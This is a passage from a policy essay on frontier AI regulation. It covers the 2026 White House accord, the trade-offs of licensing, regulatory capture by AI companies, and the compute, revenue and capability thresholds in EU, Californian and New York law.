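The Trump administration has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary pre-release review process for advanced models, but the administration missed its own 1 August deadline for announcing the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). On 29 September Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. He told reporters afterwards, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

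The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep the model from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
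4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. The accord's wording, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has the auditor assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Because the company decides what it intends, weak controls that work as designed would pass. Google's first stage of audits has the same gap, but a FARO would close it later, and the accord has no FARO.

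The accord does add something. Meta's August essay did not mention outside audits, as Pielemeier and colleagues observed, and seven weeks later Zuckerberg had promised one. The signatories also acknowledged that writing these steps into law over time might make sense, so a company could sign and still lobby for binding rules, as Anthropic has done. Engadget's *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk* reports that one critic told the BBC the accord lets firms "define what counts as safety". Microsoft did not sign. Its president, Brad Smith, told ITV that a washing machine was subject to more safety rules than AI, and that "the moment has arrived" for models able to threaten the world's cybersecurity.

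### Delay

Developers would have to wait for a licence, and Google, Meta and the administration all worry about the harm this delay could do. Google called missing out on AI's benefits "the greatest risk of all". Zuckerberg argued that rivals copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable. A one-month review would use up half of that lead.

One answer is that a review mainly delays public release. The developer still has the model during the review, and the government can use it for defence, as Meta proposes. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public but gave it to companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. If foreign laboratories learn partly by copying the outputs of American products, a later release also gives them less time to copy. A short review would therefore probably harm the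 country less than it harms the company.

This answer is much weaker for a licence to train. If AI systems help to build their successors, a pause before training also slows the next model, and rivals abroad can use that time. This objection applies more strongly to the waiting period Amodei proposed in November than to a release licence.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri gives a broader reply in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safety oversight to win a race, and argues that the security risks of AI call for stronger regulation. That is a good reason not to drop every safeguard for fear of China, but it doesn't show that a particular month of review is worth having.

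A legal deadline would deal with part of the problem. OpenAI's rule that a developer may go ahead if CAISI is late could also apply to a licensing authority. But an understaffed authority would then approve dangerous models by falling behind, so the deadline helps only if Congress pays for enough staff.

Economists also use the value of information to argue for waiting before regulating at all. The International Center for Law & Economics said in comments to regulators that a government that waits while it is uncertain can write a better rule later. This reasoning holds when mistakes are reversible. If a released model could do permanent damage, the same logic favours holding back the model, because officials can relax a strict rule later but can't recall published weights.

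### Small firms and open weights

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that certification and continuous audits have high fixed costs, which make it harder for new firms to enter a market. Waiting for a licence would add to these costs. A large company can spread them over far more sales than a small one.

The usual answer is to set a high threshold. Lehane wanted frontier rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that develop the most capable systems, and a licence could have the same limit. A firm that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP can also afford the paperwork. This meets the objection for most start-ups, which build on other companies' models. It does less for a challenger just below the threshold, which would have to apply for its first licence just as it began to threaten the leaders. Fixed costs are also a problem for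 Google's audits and OpenAI's assessments, so they are not a reason to prefer those plans to licensing.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the harder case because the developer can't withdraw them after release. A licensing authority that took irreversible harm seriously would probably refuse to license the most dangerous ones. Licensing would then amount to a ban on publishing those models' weights, even if the company could still offer them as an online service.

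Meta regards that as a serious loss. Zuckerberg argued that open software has proved more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws, and said that Hugging Face had relied on open models to patch its systems after a security incident. He also wanted American open models to beat foreign ones. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot already publish capable models, and an American licence would not stop them. TechCentral.ie points out that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, but this commercial interest doesn't affect whether its argument about foreign models is right.

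Lehane thought frontier rules could leave open models mostly alone, because most of them are not at the frontier and compete on cost, control and speed instead. That is fair for now, but in the same essay he expected open models to approach today's frontier and become broadly available, so a high threshold only postpones the conflict over open weights. If the threshold marks a fixed level of danger, open models will eventually reach it, and the authority will have to refuse them or accept the risk. If it covers only the few best models of the day, an open model that would have needed a licence last year can be released without one this year, despite having the same dangerous abilities.

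### Saying what "safe" means

A licensing authority has to tell applicants what they must prove. In November 2023, six months after Altman's testimony, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a group based at Stanford University, warned in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* that hurried regulation could "distract, fail, or backfire". They noted that putting a value such as fairness into practice involves contested choices and is sometimes technically infeasible. They also thought regulation was almost certain to miss its target while the government lacked good information about harms and performance.

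Their longer paper, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), covers disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and considers technical and institutional feasibility. A licensing rule is technically feasible if someone can measure what it requires. If a law allowed only models that give no serious help with a biological weapon, officials would need a test of that ability, a score at which help becomes serious, and a way to tell whether safeguards would hold against a determined user. The rule is institutionally feasible if an agency has the staff, access and legal power to apply it.

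*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that under American law, the First Amendment, which protects free speech, may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation such as model licensing. Lawmakers would also have to be careful about how much authority they gave a licensing agency and how courts would review its decisions, and a vague standard would be easier to challenge.

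Supporters of licensing answer by choosing narrower standards. It is easier to test whether a model can break into a well-defended network than whether it is fair, and CAISI and UK AISI have gained experience of such security tests since 2023. The objection has therefore lost some of its force for dangerous abilities, but it remains strong for safeguards. Anthropic would let an agency act against a "significant risk" of catastrophe, and two competent evaluators could disagree about whether the same test results show such a risk. There are still no widely adopted technical standards or certification regimes, according to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, and courts often lack mature ways to weigh probabilistic technical evidence.

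Lighter rules face the same difficulty. The Stanford group applied its questions to disclosure and auditing too, and Google's auditors would at first check companies against their own frameworks because no common standard exists. But a government that requires disclosure on the basis of a poor test still gets some information, whereas a licensing authority that relies on the same test may refuse a harmless model or officially approve a dangerous one. That is a good reason to begin with compulsory testing and publication while the tests are poor, unless the possible harm is so great that even a crude power to stop a release is worth having.

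Guha and colleagues recommended that governments first improve their understanding of AI risks, which is close to the advice of Anderljung and colleagues. Compulsory CAISI evaluations like those OpenAI proposes would help with this and would also produce much of the evidence officials would need to write a licensing standard later.

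## The case that companies would capture the regulator

In 2023 Microsoft offered to help write the requirements for a licence that it would need. Critics of licensing expect offers like this to lead to regulatory capture, but they disagree about what a captured authority would do. Some think it would write strict rules that only the largest laboratories could meet, while others think it would require almost nothing of anyone.

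### Stigler's theory of licences

The worry about over-demanding rules goes back to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Writers on "regulatory capture" nearly always start from his article, although he never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

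Stigler argued that existing firms benefit more from control over who may enter their industry than from a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. Licensing gives existing firms that control, since operating without a licence is an offence. His best example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In road haulage, the number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades, even though the freight they carried grew enormously and regulators received more than 5,000 applications for new certificates every year.

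Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, but it wasn't worth any one driver's time to study the quotas and campaign against them, while it was well worth the oil companies' effort to defend them.

Stigler's statistics gave his thesis only weak support. He looked at when American states began to license 11 occupations, expecting states to license large and urban occupations earlier. More than half of the relationships he measured were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. A critic in ProMarket, an online magazine on economics and politics, argues that Stigler overclaimed when he wrote that regulation serves industry "as a rule".

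The Board could turn an airline away because it thought the public already had enough airlines. An AI authority could not openly give that reason if, as Amodei proposes, it could refuse a model only for specified dangers. It would have to exclude newcomers indirectly, through requirements they can't afford to meet or tests designed around the leading companies' methods.

### How an authority comes to share the industry's view

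Capture can begin with an ordinary request for help. Suppose a new licensing authority has to decide which test shows that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon. Its officials have never trained a frontier model, so they ask the laboratories that have. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture partly because policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant companies, which have interests of their own. A company can benefit without lying, by handing over the results that suit it and delaying the rest.

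The authority then needs staff, and many of the people who can judge a frontier model have worked for a developer or may want to. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed policy experts about this kind of influence. One expected the industry to be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Another recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a public policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum, a meeting to inform senators about AI. Cases like this help explain why people worry about capture, although this one doesn't show that the hire got Microsoft its second seat.

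After enough meetings, officials may also adopt the companies' definition of the problem. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have more figures than anyone else. If the argument is only about the pass mark for AI models on a biology test, officials may never ask whether they chose the right risks to test for. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture need not be corrupt, and an official who has come to see AI as the laboratories do may be sincere.

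Finally, officials write the shared view into the rules. The same former staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which spares them new spending and forces their competitors to do the same. Microsoft's Blueprint partly fits this description, because Microsoft and OpenAI were already reviewing frontier models before release when Microsoft proposed making such reviews compulsory. But officials who depend on companies could just as well write a weak rule, if the companies persuade them that current practice is good enough for everyone.

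### A test for the charge

Almost any rule helps some company, so an accusation of capture is easy to make. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. The regulation must be consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". According to The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they noted that most people who allege capture don't rigorously try to show that the industry caused the result.

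To meet this test, a critic of a licensing rule would need to describe a rule that would have served the public interest, perhaps drawing on experts with no stake in it. The critic would then have to show that the real rules repeatedly differ from it in the industry's favour, and that companies worked to bring this about. Early drafts and records of meetings would help. If independent experts had asked for the same requirement as Microsoft, Microsoft's gain from it would prove very little. Another article in ProMarket points out that a wasteful rule is not enough to show capture either, because officials can write a bad rule without any company's help.

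The public interest is the hardest part to define. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, competitiveness and preventing harm. An authority that refused to let a company publish a dangerous model's weights would help prevent harm but somewhat hinder innovation and competitiveness, so two honest critics could disagree about whether the industry had captured the authority.

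At the end of 2026, the United States has no federal authority that licenses advanced AI, so companies can't have captured one. People who allege capture are either predicting that companies would capture such an authority or claiming that companies have prevented its creation.

### Sacks and the "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the Trump administration's "AI czar", predicts that companies would capture the regulator. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and blamed it for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). In March 2026 Sacks said that Anthropic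 wanted a "permissioning regime" in Washington for new models and for sales of AI chips, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site that also dislikes the idea.

By August Sacks was calling it "a DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans wait for driving licences. He expected long queues of models awaiting approval. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks believes Anthropic is using fear to get rules that "only Anthropic can easily comply with", which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models.

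The people spreading fear of a technology may be sincere. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how campaigners can persuade officials over many meetings to focus on a technology's possible harms. This gives industry lobbyists a chance to shape the resulting rules in their own interests.

The cost of a rule could keep rivals out. Suppose a licence costs every applicant $50 million a year in staff, testing, security and audits. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn, so the licence would take about 0.08% of it. For a small developer with revenue of $250 million, the licence would take 20%, a share about 260 times as large.

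Fixed costs have had this effect elsewhere. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies cope far better than small innovators with the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective. Many smaller banks left the market after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which were meant to make banks safer.

At the frontier, though, the imaginary $50 million licence is cheap compared with training. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers to entry where companies are already paying for "billion-dollar training runs", and the licence would cost only 5% as much as one of those. A six-month wait for a first licence could hurt a newcomer more than the cost, because it would have to pay its engineers and its datacentre bills with nothing to sell, while an established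 company could rely on income from its existing products.

Sacks's argument therefore works best against a slow authority, or one that licenses companies far behind the leaders. Anthropic does campaign for regulation and might gain from it, but to meet Carpenter and Moss's test, Sacks would still have to show that the rules it wants are bad for the public. Anthropic's revenue doesn't settle that question, and neither does the fact, noted in Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies.

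### Smaller developers and threatened professions

A licensing regime might put developers like Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses, at a disadvantage. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a written submission to senators, Cohere described itself as a competitor of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic that, unlike them, had not taken billions of dollars from a technology giant. In 2025 Cohere urged the Trump administration to make AI adoption a centrepiece of its AI Action Plan.

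For a company in this position, who writes the rules may matter more than what a licence costs. Microsoft and OpenAI would naturally suggest tests that suit the products and methods they know. A developer with a different kind of product might have to build a new testing programme to pass those tests, even if its models were no more dangerous. Outsiders would struggle to spot this disadvantage because every company would formally face the same tests.

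Others besides AI companies also have a reason to influence the authority. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, including teachers, lawyers, media companies and much of health care. They might want a licensing authority to hold back products that compete with them. Stigler noticed the same thing in other trades, such as butter producers who wanted the state to suppress margarine. This would be a different failure from capture by developers, and giving developers less access would not prevent it.

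### Critics who fear weak rules

Many academic and civil-society critics think companies are more likely to avoid regulation than to use it to protect themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns of a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that has delayed meaningful regulation in past policy debates until long after it was needed. On this view, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is more worrying than anything Anthropic has proposed.

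Most of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues shared this fear. The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and think-tank staff from the United States, Britain and the European Union. The researchers did not contact anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

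Agenda-setting, which means steering what officials discuss and in what terms, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. Information management, where companies withhold awkward facts or release flattering ones, came up in nine. Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives came up in seven, and influence over the media also came up in seven.

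One think-tank executive worried that companies were setting the agenda for regulation through their voluntary commitments. Microsoft's pledges fit that description because the company published its own outline of a licensing regime before Congress had one. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

Only three interviewees talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One was the economist who mentioned billion-dollar training runs. The other said that developers' products were not yet a commercial success, so they had no market position to defend. That point was fair in early 2024 but is weaker now, because a company with revenue of $65 billion a year does have a market position to defend.

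The sample was small and not random, so the counts mainly reflect the concerns of informed outsiders at the time. They don't show how often the influence worked. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases in 100 news articles, all published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common cases involved arguments such as "regulation stifles innovation", and violations or contentious interpretations of laws such as those on privacy and copyright.

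Many of these cases would fail Carpenter and Moss's test. A company can claim that regulation stifles innovation without changing any rules, and a company that breaks copyright law is evading the law rather than controlling whoever enforces it. The study is better evidence of how hard the industry tries to influence regulation than of how often it succeeds.

### What companies put in writing

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for a more specific kind of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with so much technical material that nobody else can keep up. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

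Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less in their public comments than other organisations did. In comments of equal length, universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

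But a company's most valuable knowledge is often unpublished, so the company can't cite it and may prefer to share it in a private meeting. Companies can also leave the formal arguments to trade associations, which often represent the same businesses. These associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies, and Tran and colleagues suggest that the two may be dividing the work.

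The number of citations is also a poor measure of influence. Tran and colleagues mention earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite Love, who studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discussed comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them. Companies clearly have some influence over federal rules in general, but there is still no good measure of their influence over AI rules.

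### Replies and remedies

A company that gains from a rule may still be right to support it. Kahn points out that restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. A frontier laboratory costs far more to open than a restaurant, so competition among laboratories may be more fragile. But the same reasoning applies to Peltzman's drug companies, since patients can benefit from safety trials even if the trials also protect large firms. An AI licence could likewise benefit the public even if it protects large AI companies.

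Reiss (2014) argues that close contact with companies can also give an agency better information, improve compliance and prevent unintended consequences. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter say they found that capture varies in degree, and they think governments can do something to prevent it. They reject the old view that powerful firms inevitably get the regulation they want.

Amodei answered Sacks that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, for example by exempting companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Stigler's own evidence gives some reason to think such exemptions can survive the political process. When the government allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have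 more influence in politics than in the market. Exemptions address the danger Sacks describes, but they don't prevent weak rules, since the large companies could still write the rules that apply to them.

Public records would help with both dangers. If Microsoft advised a licensing authority on where to set a threshold, the authority could publish the advice next to the draft rule, without any details that would help someone misuse a model. Outsiders could then see what the company asked for and what it got, which is the evidence that Carpenter and Moss's test requires. Tran and colleagues could do their study because most agencies publish the comments they receive, although the researchers had to file freedom of information requests for 146 of them. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would be enough. Publishing a record of a meeting doesn't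 make an official less dependent on what the company said there.

For that, the authority needs its own knowledge. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funded independently of the industry, and mention full funding for NIST as one way to build it. Asking professors instead of companies may not work, since a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Companies have also helped pay for technical staff in government. The former congressional staffer said that technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to adopt the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be because the experts understand AI better or because they think like the companies. A government that paid the experts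 itself would have less reason to suspect that they think like the companies.

One European think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that the stage before anyone has drafted a law may be the most important, because it determines what the law will look like. Microsoft's offers to help define the threshold and the requirements concern that stage. Consumer groups, smaller developers and independent scientists would therefore need to join those discussions from the start, because a public comment period on a finished draft comes too late to change its basic design.

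Some of the other proposals target the officials themselves. Like Anderljung and colleagues, Wei and colleagues would restrict the jobs officials may take after leaving government, but they warn that a government also needs people who know the industry. Birhane and colleagues want binding rules for all contact between government and industry. According to ProMarket, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has proposed that inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, assess whether an industry has captured an agency. Rules like these can catch conflicts of interest, but many of the experts saw no practical remedy when officials simply come to share the industry's assumptions.

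Governments could also hand much of the work to competing private regulators. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) suggests that a government could then supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and would have several sources of expertise to compare. The paper acknowledges the risk that private regulators, which want to sell their services to AI companies, might help them cheat. Anthropic's plan for independent evaluators carries a similar risk if developers can choose their own. An authority could reduce this risk by assigning an evaluator to each developer and collecting the fees itself, so that an evaluator would not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report.

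## Where the threshold should lie, and who can say

Microsoft's first pledge was to help governments decide which models need a licence. A company can gain a great deal by influencing this decision, because raising the threshold tenfold could exempt all of its models. It may also be right about where the threshold should lie. To judge its advice, officials need to know what each kind of threshold measures and who holds the figures.

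A threshold based on developer size is the easiest to apply, because officials need only the company's accounts, which auditors already check. But revenue mainly shows whether a company can afford to comply, and a company of any size can build a dangerous model or a harmless one.

To use a compute threshold, officials need to know how many operations a training run uses and how many it takes to produce a dangerous ability. The developer can calculate the first figure before training starts, so everyone can know in advance whether the rules apply. The second figure is a forecast that keeps changing.

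A capability threshold is the kind most closely tied to the danger. To use one, officials need a list of abilities, a test for each, a score at which the ability becomes dangerous, and confidence that the testers brought out the model's full abilities. Officials can't test a model before it is trained, so this kind of threshold works better for a licence to release a model than for a licence to start training one.

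### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

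Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 9×10^24 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^25. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, the total is 3.6×10^25, between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26. A developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26 on that much text.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the rule. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion per token, training it would take 3.6×10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. An outsider who knew only the total number of parameters would overestimate the compute by a factor of ten.

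Officials can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed the chips achieve. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, perform about 3.1×10^25 operations. The datacentre operator has most of these records, so a regulator could compare the developer's figure with the operator's. Microsoft's idea that operators should report very large training runs would help with this, though less so for Microsoft's own models, because Microsoft is both the developer and the operator.

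The public usually can't make either calculation, because developers keep the inputs secret. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would bar independent evaluators from disclosing confidential details such as a model's "architecture, cost, or size". Developers have good commercial reasons for this secrecy, but as a result only the developer and whoever can demand its records may know whether a model is above the threshold.

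### How a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about two years. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives a slower rate, with efficiency often doubling every 16 months. At that rate, the same tenfold fall would take almost four and a half years.

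The difference between these rates matters for current laws. American states took their threshold of 10^26 FLOP from President Biden's executive order of autumn 2023, a little over three years ago. Matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at that time would now take about 3×10^24 FLOP at the faster rate, or 2×10^25 at the slower one. Both figures are below the American threshold, and the first is also below the European threshold of 10^25. However, neither rate measures dangerous abilities specifically, and the compute needed for those may fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed for general performance.

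Growing budgets create the opposite problem by pushing more models over a fixed threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. A regulator should therefore raise the threshold if it wants to cover only the leading models, but lower it if it wants to cover every model with a given dangerous ability.

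France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and letting developers rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold is risky. Rebuttal would spare harmless models, but it wouldn't address dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

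Training compute also leaves out the computation done when a model is used, which weakens it further as a measure of capability. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 2×10^11 operations for each token it writes. Its user can let it write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, have it attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt, or set many copies to work together. Each of these can improve the results without changing the model's weights, and none counts as training. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much computation their users run.

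Companies already allow for this in their own tests. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the February 2026 version of its policy on dangerous capabilities, evaluators may connect a model to tools or other agents to find out what it can really do. They are supposed to extrapolate from their results to the resources a likely attacker would have. Microsoft also repeats its first round of screening at least every six months, since better tools can improve a model it has already released.

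Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2×10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the American threshold, but the model may pick up much of the larger one's ability. New York's legislators once had a separate test for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The legislators later dropped this test. CSIS points out that a law written around distillation could miss small, powerful models made in other ways.

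### The lines in law and in Anthropic's proposal

| Rule | Training compute | Company size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with "systemic risk" | Above 10^25 FLOP, or the European Commission designates the model | No minimum | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53, full duties | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in gross revenue a year, including affiliates | In force since January 2026 |
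| New York's RAISE Act, full duties | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in gross revenue a year | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's framework | Above 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in AI research spending, a year | Proposal of June 2026 |

These thresholds determine who must test, report and publish. None of them determines who needs a licence, but a licensing law would need a threshold of the same kind.

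The European threshold is the broadest, since it has no minimum company size. Europe also has a lower tier, at 10^23 FLOP, for basic duties on documentation and copyright. California's compute threshold is ten times higher than the main European one, but the text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts the computing used after the first training run for fine-tuning (further training on specialised material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes. A developer that spent 9×10^25 FLOP on the first run and 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning would therefore exceed California's threshold.

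Under SB 53, only developers with at least $500 million in revenue have the heavier duties, such as writing and following a safety framework. Smaller developers that train models using more than 10^26 FLOP must still publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, although CSIS describes the law as covering only the larger developers.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's RAISE Act at first covered only models that both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Cheaper computing could have weakened this test. If the price fell below $1 per 10^18 operations, a developer could pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and escape the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final version uses California's definition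 of a covered model and its revenue threshold for large developers.

The rules in Anthropic's framework apply only to a developer whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that also has either the revenue or the research spending in the table. Because both conditions are required, a company with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in AI research spending could train a model of any size without coming under the rules.

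Anthropic's earlier proposal, in July 2025, set a lower revenue threshold of $100 million, or alternatively $1 billion in spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. California's bill made the same change that summer, from $100 million to $500 million in revenue. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed this among several changes "to address opposition concerns". Nothing about the dangers of AI models had made $500 million a better figure than $100 million. The higher threshold exempts more companies, which may be reasonable, but it is a judgement about burdens and political support rather than a technical finding.

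Anthropic counts only revenue from AI, while California counts all of a company's revenue. Lawfare illustrates why this matters with Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service and the law counted the computing Alibaba had already used, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer. But if the law counted only Airbnb's own computing, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could build on other developers' open models, offer something close to the frontier and face little oversight.

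Lawfare suggests counting all the computing that went into a model but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer. Another possible solution is in Microsoft's framework, which screens a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning took more than a third as much computing as the original training. If nobody outside the original developer knows how much computing the original training took, Microsoft uses a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold instead. Tuning a model for customer service would take far less computing than that.

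### Whether the law has moved to capabilities

In 2023 Microsoft called training compute a "tractable proxy" for what a model can do, but an imperfect one that was unlikely to last, because it expected better algorithms and new designs to break the link between compute and capability. It still suggested starting with a compute threshold and moving to a capability threshold "in short order". More than three years later, Europe has made that move on paper, and the United States has hardly made it at all.

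Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by Prighter, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model qualifies, so the legal test is capability, and compute is a proxy for it. The Act also requires the Commission to update the number when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary.

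In practice, the compute threshold has received more attention than the criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note on its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but put off work on the criteria. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. Staffing may partly explain the focus on compute. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives the size of the Commission's evaluation unit when the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers in August. A unit of 36 people can check a compute figure much more easily than it can test every strong model on the market.

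California instead requires large developers to describe the capability thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company writes its own thresholds, which affect what it must do under its own framework but not whether the law covers it.

Legislators also made the threshold harder to change by removing the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. The first criterion counts against a capability threshold, since nobody knows for certain before training what a model will be able to do. The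 last counts against a compute threshold, because developers keep their compute figures private. Revenue does best on all three, although it is the weakest indicator of danger.

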